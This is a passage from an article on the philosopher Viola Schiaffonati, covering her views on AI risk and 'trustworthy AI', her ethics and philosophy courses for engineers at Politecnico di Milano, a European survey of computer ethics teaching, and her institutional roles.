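Schiaffonati opened the Vienna talk with two well-known warnings: the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety's statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She then turned to what she calls in her slides "more concrete risks", including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to the environment. In the companion chapter, she and her co-authors also favor research on "more mundane" risks. She doesn't say in either work how likely she thinks superintelligence or human extinction is.

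Her framework could include extinction, but it would be less useful there because everyone would be exposed. Measures could only reduce the hazard or make people better able to withstand it.

She accepts the AI Act's plan of matching rules to levels of risk but thinks that focusing on hazard alone can put systems at the wrong level. In her slides, she gives deepfakes as an example of a limited-risk technology that becomes very risky when enough people see what it produces. She also lists a lack of governance among the sources of risk, which suggests that she sees regulators as part of the system they regulate.

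### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Schiaffonati defends the phrase "trustworthy AI" in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti et al., 2023), written with Zanotti, Petrolo and Chiffi. The phrase is the guiding idea of the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group published in 2019 and from which the AI Act partly grew. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

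Most philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance. People rely on a heating system to keep them warm, but they don't expect it to mean well. On Annette Baier's influential account, someone who trusts a person also counts on that person's goodwill. AI systems have no goodwill and no moral obligations, so on this view they are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Critics conclude that people should speak only of reliable AI.

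Other philosophers base trust on performance. In one version, doctors trust a diagnostic system once they rely on it without continuing to check how well it works. On this view, people can trust a machine, but trust differs very little from reliance.

The four ask what people need the idea of trustworthy AI for, rather than which account of trust is correct. They think that dispute has reached a stalemate, because philosophers disagree even about which relationships count as trust. The 2019 guidelines list seven requirements. Accuracy and resistance to attack both fall under one of them, technical robustness and safety, while the others include human oversight, privacy, transparency and fairness. The four conclude that the point of the phrase "trustworthy AI" is to hold AI to ethical standards as well as technical ones.

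Their main example is software that detects skin cancer from images. In testing, such programs have often matched or beaten human doctors. But some of them do significantly worse on dark skin, and nobody can easily reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis. If a diagnosis is wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. A hospital that asked only about average accuracy would miss all of this. (Schiaffonati also worked on the problem of opaque systems in a 2023 chapter with Matteucci and others, about explaining machine perception in self-driving cars.)

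They then separate trust between humans from human trust in AI. Trust between humans may depend on goodwill and obligation, while trust in AI depends on features such as fairness and transparency. Both require reliability and something more, and both give some assurance to a person at risk. The paper compares this with climbing an old ladder while a colleague holds it. The climber could still fall, but the colleague has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose.

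This deals with Metzinger's objection, which assumes that any trust must resemble trust between people. It also raises the worry that the four have just given an old word a new meaning. They reply that the shared core justifies using the word "trust" for AI systems but not for thermostats, because AI systems act more autonomously, often opaquely, and their decisions affect people's lives far more.

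A critic could instead keep the word "reliance" and widen it to include ethical standards. Zanotti and colleagues answer that this might encourage people to treat ethics as a design problem and so take responsibility away from humans. They add that reliance can hardly capture the risk and vulnerability that trust involves. Neither reply is very convincing. A company could just as easily treat trustworthiness as a list of design requirements. And one of the paper's own examples of reliance is a seat belt, which people rely on because a crash could injure them.

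The ladder comparison has a similar problem. The colleague's obligation reassures the climber, but a skin-cancer program has no obligations. Any such assurance a patient has comes from the obligations of the developers, the hospital and the regulator. It might be simpler to say that the patient trusts those people and relies on the program. This criticism doesn't undermine the practical case for the phrase, since the guidelines recommend fairness and oversight whatever philosophers call the result.

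Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, offer a second answer to the objection. They say it rests on two assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether people mean the word "trust" literally. Dropping either one answers the objection. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, the four had already raised the second option, suggesting that "trustworthy AI" could be a metaphor based on features that AI systems share with trustworthy people. That option seems easier to defend because it needs no new kind of trust. Schiaffonati also published "Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies" in 2024, on technologies that designers use to steer people towards better behaviour.

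### Digital humanism

Schiaffonati has also helped promote digital humanism, a movement that began in Vienna and aims to have people shape digital technology around human values and needs. She and Hannes Werthner, one of the movement's founders, organised the digital humanism track at a conference on AI in Crete in October 2023 (Steffen, 2025, *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*). She also ran a session there on how AI is affecting academic research.

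Schiaffonati argues that the digital humanism movement needs epistemology as well as ethics. In her essay *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, she notes that many people hope to make computing more mature and credible by adopting the experimental standards of natural science. For example, AI researchers worry about a reproducibility crisis because other people often cannot repeat their results. She complains that these researchers take the importance of reproducibility for granted and don't ask what it should mean in AI.

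Ten laboratories could repeat a test of a skin-cancer program on the same images and get the same excellent score. If the images included few patients with dark skin, all ten would miss any failure on those patients. A hospital that wants to treat its patients fairly therefore has to know what the test measured and which patients it included.

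## What does she teach, and which institutions does she help to run?

Schiaffonati mainly teaches philosophy and ethics to computer engineers and tries to connect these subjects with their technical work. She also coordinates META, Politecnico's group for the humanities and social sciences, and chairs two of the university's ethics committees. Her students seem to like the courses, but there is little evidence about whether they make better decisions afterwards.

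### Two courses for computer engineers

Schiaffonati began teaching philosophy to Politecnico's computer engineers in 2007, in an Italian course called "Temi filosofici dell'informatica". Philosophical Issues of Computer Science replaced it in 2012, and she added Computer Ethics in 2016. Her CV of March 2024 lists these last two, both five-credit master's courses, as current. At that time she was also a teaching assistant on the AI course, a role she had held since 2004.

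Schiaffonati describes the three parts of the philosophy course in *Philosophical Issues of Computer Science*. Students first learn some tools of conceptual analysis, then apply them to ideas such as computation, machine thought, simulation and experiments with robots. Finally, each student writes an original paper, which Schiaffonati supervises with the standards of scientific publications in mind. The paper counts for half the grade, and an oral discussion of the paper and related topics for the other half.

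Politecnico di Milano's schedule for spring 2020 set aside ten of 23 classes for supervising students' papers. Students read Alan Turing on whether machines can think, and John Searle's "Chinese room" argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle imagines a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. They also read Newell and Simon's paper on machines as experiments, and one by Fred Brooks, who saw computer scientists as toolmakers.

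The Computer Ethics course starts with responsibility. Students distinguish passive responsibility, answering for something that has already gone wrong, from active responsibility, trying to prevent it. Schiaffonati's *Computer Ethics* lists the later topics, which include ethical theories, privacy, software ownership, and the professional codes of the ACM and the IEEE, two computing and engineering societies. She also teaches the "ethical cycle", a procedure for problems that have no clear formulation or single right answer. Students state the problem, list the possible actions, evaluate them and reconsider their choice.

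In autumn 2019, according to Politecnico di Milano's schedule, the readings included Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which argues that a technical design can settle a political question, and *The Circle*, Dave Eggers's novel about an internet company that wants to abolish privacy. A guest lecturer presented the "ethical knob", an imagined control that would let passengers set how a self-driving car weighs their lives against other people's. Students gave presentations in six of the 24 classes. As in the philosophy course, an oral discussion decides half the grade. The discussion has probably become more important since 2019, because a chatbot can now write a plausible student paper.

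### Why should engineers study philosophy?

Schiaffonati gave her reasons in "Future Reflective Practitioners", a 2013 chapter based on her own teaching. According to *Chapter 7 Future Reflective Practitioners* (2023), a summary of the chapter, she thinks that besides ethics, engineers also need the history of scientific ideas and the philosophy of mind, science, technology and engineering.

Her argument depends on a broad idea of responsibility, which covers both particular design decisions and an engineer's moral attitudes, and everything in between. Engineers can be responsible in this sense only if they can question their tools, methods and results, and to do that they have to examine concepts that technical courses usually take for granted. History helps by showing that people developed these concepts over time and could have developed them differently. Conceptual analysis is also useful,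 because a badly framed question can mislead even someone who calculates correctly.

Many of Schiaffonati's students assumed that the brain works like a computer. She asked them what would make the statement true, and they found that the answer depended on what they meant by "computer". In the part on simulation, students learned that results are always somewhat uncertain, so it is often better to ask how reliable a result is than whether it is true. In the part on ethics, they could not decide who should own a program without first asking what kind of thing software is.

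Simulation is the strongest of these examples, since an engineer who trusts a simulation too much may approve a dangerous machine. It is harder to name a design decision that would change if an engineer thought carefully about whether the brain is a computer. A sceptic could also say that a good course on simulation ought to teach its limits anyway, without a philosopher. Some of Politecnico's faculty were sceptical when the philosophy courses began. Schiaffonati's best answer is that the existing courses didn't seem to be doing this. In conversations, instructors who taught the technical courses said that students had trouble analysing scientific and technical concepts critically, though that is only their impression.

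She also proposed introducing philosophy into engineering courses from the first year of the bachelor's degree, and perhaps making her own elective compulsory in some master's tracks.

### Ethics in a course on power systems

In 2021 Schiaffonati and the electrical engineer Samuele Grillo began a master's course called Power Systems: Ethical Implications and Social Consequences. Schiaffonati (2023), in *Power systems, ethical issues, and social implications*, explains that they teach every lecture together to make the ethical analysis part of the technical material. Many universities instead send engineering students to a separate ethics course, where the teacher may know little about their field.

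Schiaffonati and Grillo also designed a thought experiment about technologies that steer people towards better behaviour, applied to power systems. Schiaffonati thinks thought experiments are useful in teaching because they can widen and discipline the imagination, but teachers have to design them carefully if they want to leave the questions open.

A class could consider a grid operator that delays every household's washing machine until there is enough wind power. The engineer can estimate how much fuel the delay would save and whether the network needs it, while the philosopher can ask who agreed to it and whether a family with a sick child may override it. If everyone used the override, the delay would save nothing, so students have to consider both sets of questions before they can design the override. Joint teaching suits this kind of problem, though it takes two teachers for every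 lecture.

She also taught bioethics from 2019 to 2023 in the joint programme in medicine and engineering that Politecnico runs with Humanitas University. From 2020 she gave an ethics seminar in a master's in cyber risk run with Bocconi University. Since 2016 she has helped teach research ethics to doctoral students from across Politecnico.

Her online course Ethics of Artificial Intelligence came out in 2021 on Coursera and Politecnico's own platform. It takes about 11 hours and uses case studies to introduce the main ethical theories. It covers the roles of citizens and institutions as well as AI professionals. The course can reach far more people than a class in Milan. Its weekly quizzes can check whether students remember a theory, but they are a poor way to find out whether students can apply it to a new case. In 2023 she followed it with an online course on academic integrity.

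### A survey of 61 universities

From 2019 to 2021 Schiaffonati also led a task in Ethics4EU, a European project to develop teaching materials on computer ethics, and she is the eighth of 16 authors of its survey of how much ethics universities teach. For *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes*, Stavrakakis, Gordon and colleagues (2021) sent an online questionnaire to 152 universities in 30 European countries in January 2020 and advertised it on social media. After six weeks they had answers from 61 universities in 23 countries, a response rate of about 40%.

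Of the 61 universities, 39 taught computer ethics. Of those, 26 spent ten hours or less on it per semester, and only seven spent more than 20. Schiaffonati's Computer Ethics course had 24 classes in autumn 2019, so it would have taken more than 20 hours even if each class had lasted only an hour. Only 15% of respondents at universities that taught ethics thought their university taught enough of it.

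At the universities that taught no computer ethics, the main obstacles were practical. Of their respondents, 73% cited a lack of time, 73% a lack of available staff and 50% a lack of expertise, while only 14% agreed that ethics wasn't that important. A few objected to teaching it, saying that employers don't ask for it or that students should have learned ethics from their families and schools.

Ethics was on the programme at 18 of the 19 technical universities but at only 21 of the 42 general ones. This is surprising, since general universities are more likely to have philosophers who could teach it. Perhaps the general universities leave ethics to other faculties; one respondent said that computing students could take an ethics module elsewhere in the university. If so, a university that has philosophers still needs somebody to bring them into the computing degree.

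The universities also taught ethics unevenly across subjects, with 64% including it in AI teaching but only 14% in scientific computing and simulation. Schiaffonati's work suggests that this is a mistake, because people use simulations to make decisions that affect others.

The reported share of universities that teach ethics is probably too high, since people who already care about the subject are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Each university's answers also came from one person, who may not have known what every colleague taught. To check whether the many Italian responses had distorted the results, Stavrakakis and colleagues left out answers one at a time, then left out Italian ones in pairs and threes. The overall trends held, but this check could not test the effect of the missing answers from about 90 universities that were contacted and did not reply.

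### Does the teaching change anyone's judgement?

There is little evidence of how well Schiaffonati's own courses work. By 2013 she had taught about 60 students a year for eight years (presumably counting an earlier course for mathematical engineers, which began in 2005). Their comments were very positive, and she thought their papers showed that they could apply philosophical analysis to engineering. But she had no quantitative data, partly because the course was an elective, and students who choose a philosophy course may already be more reflective than their classmates. Ten years later she described the early results of the power systems course as promising, but said she had not systematically analysed the questionnaires or the students' work.

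Other courses often rely on the same sort of evidence. *Practising responsibility* (2025) describes an ethics course on language technology in Groningen, Pavia and Turin, in which students gave talks in high schools and made materials for the public. The teachers judged the course a great success based on the students' work and feedback. Having students explain ethics to teenagers is a good idea, but their work and feedback don't show how they will act when an employer presses them to meet a deadline.

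In a 2014 American study that Stavrakakis and colleagues reviewed, over two thirds of students said computer ethics was important and predicted that it would influence their decisions. A more encouraging 2019 study from the same review found that case studies combined with discussion and role-playing worked better than traditional lectures, and that students became more open to other views and better at critical thinking. However, teachers needed a lot of time to prepare. In the European survey, 81% of universities that taught ethics used lectures regularly, and only 13% used role-playing.

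A better test would be to give students a flawed design before and after the course, without mentioning ethics, and count the problems they noticed. Students taking a different course would do the same exercise. Schiaffonati's proposal to make her course compulsory in some tracks would have helped, because students in the other tracks could have served as the comparison group. It would still take years to learn whether the effect lasted into their working lives.

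### META and the ethics committees

In 2017 Schiaffonati founded META with the philosopher Simona Chiodo and the sociologist Paolo Volonté. She now coordinates the group, which brings together people in the humanities and social sciences from across Politecnico. Like her, most of its members belong to technical or design departments. Members include a philosopher in mechanical engineering who studies the ethics of self-driving cars, a specialist in energy diplomacy in the energy department, and a doctoral student working on the ethics of university research into defence technology. Chiffi and Zanotti, who write with her on AI risk, are also members.

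This arrangement makes courses like the one on power systems easier to organise, since the philosopher and the engineer may already work in the same building. But a philosopher whose post depends on an engineering department may hesitate to criticise its research. A group that crosses departments gives its members some colleagues who don't depend on the same department.

Her other main roles are listed below, with starting dates from her March 2024 CV. Politecnico di Milano's newer profile confirms that the first five are current.

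| Body | What it is for | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| Research Ethics Committee, Politecnico | Considers the ethics of the university's research | Vice-chair from 2022, now chair |
| Committee of the Code of Ethics and Conduct, Politecnico | Deals with the university's rules of conduct | Chair since 2019 |
| Informatics and Society laboratory | Studies computing and society for CINI, a consortium of Italian universities | Director since 2019 |
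| IDEA League ethics working group | Connects work on ethics at five European technical universities | Chair since 2018 |
| *Science and Engineering Ethics* | Publishes academic research on the ethics of science and engineering | On the editorial board from 2021, associate editor since 2022 |
| European Commission expert group on AI and data in teaching and learning | Advised the Commission's education department | Member in 2021–22 |
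| *Mondo Digitale* | Magazine of AICA, the Italian computing association | Editor-in-chief from 2013, still listed in March 2024 |

It is unclear whether she still edits *Mondo Digitale*. Politecnico's newer profile doesn't mention the editorship. Coursera lists it, but that page is out of date.

Her work on the research ethics committee is the closest to her philosophy. One of van de Poel's conditions is that the roles in an experiment be separate. A committee can help engineers meet it, because someone other than the designer judges whether a trial should go ahead. She also helped revise Politecnico's code of conduct in 2018–19, before she became chair of the committee responsible for it.

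Schiaffonati ran the IDEA League's doctoral school on the ethics of science and technology from March to June 2021. The IDEA League is a network in which Politecnico works with ETH Zurich, TU Delft, RWTH Aachen and Chalmers.
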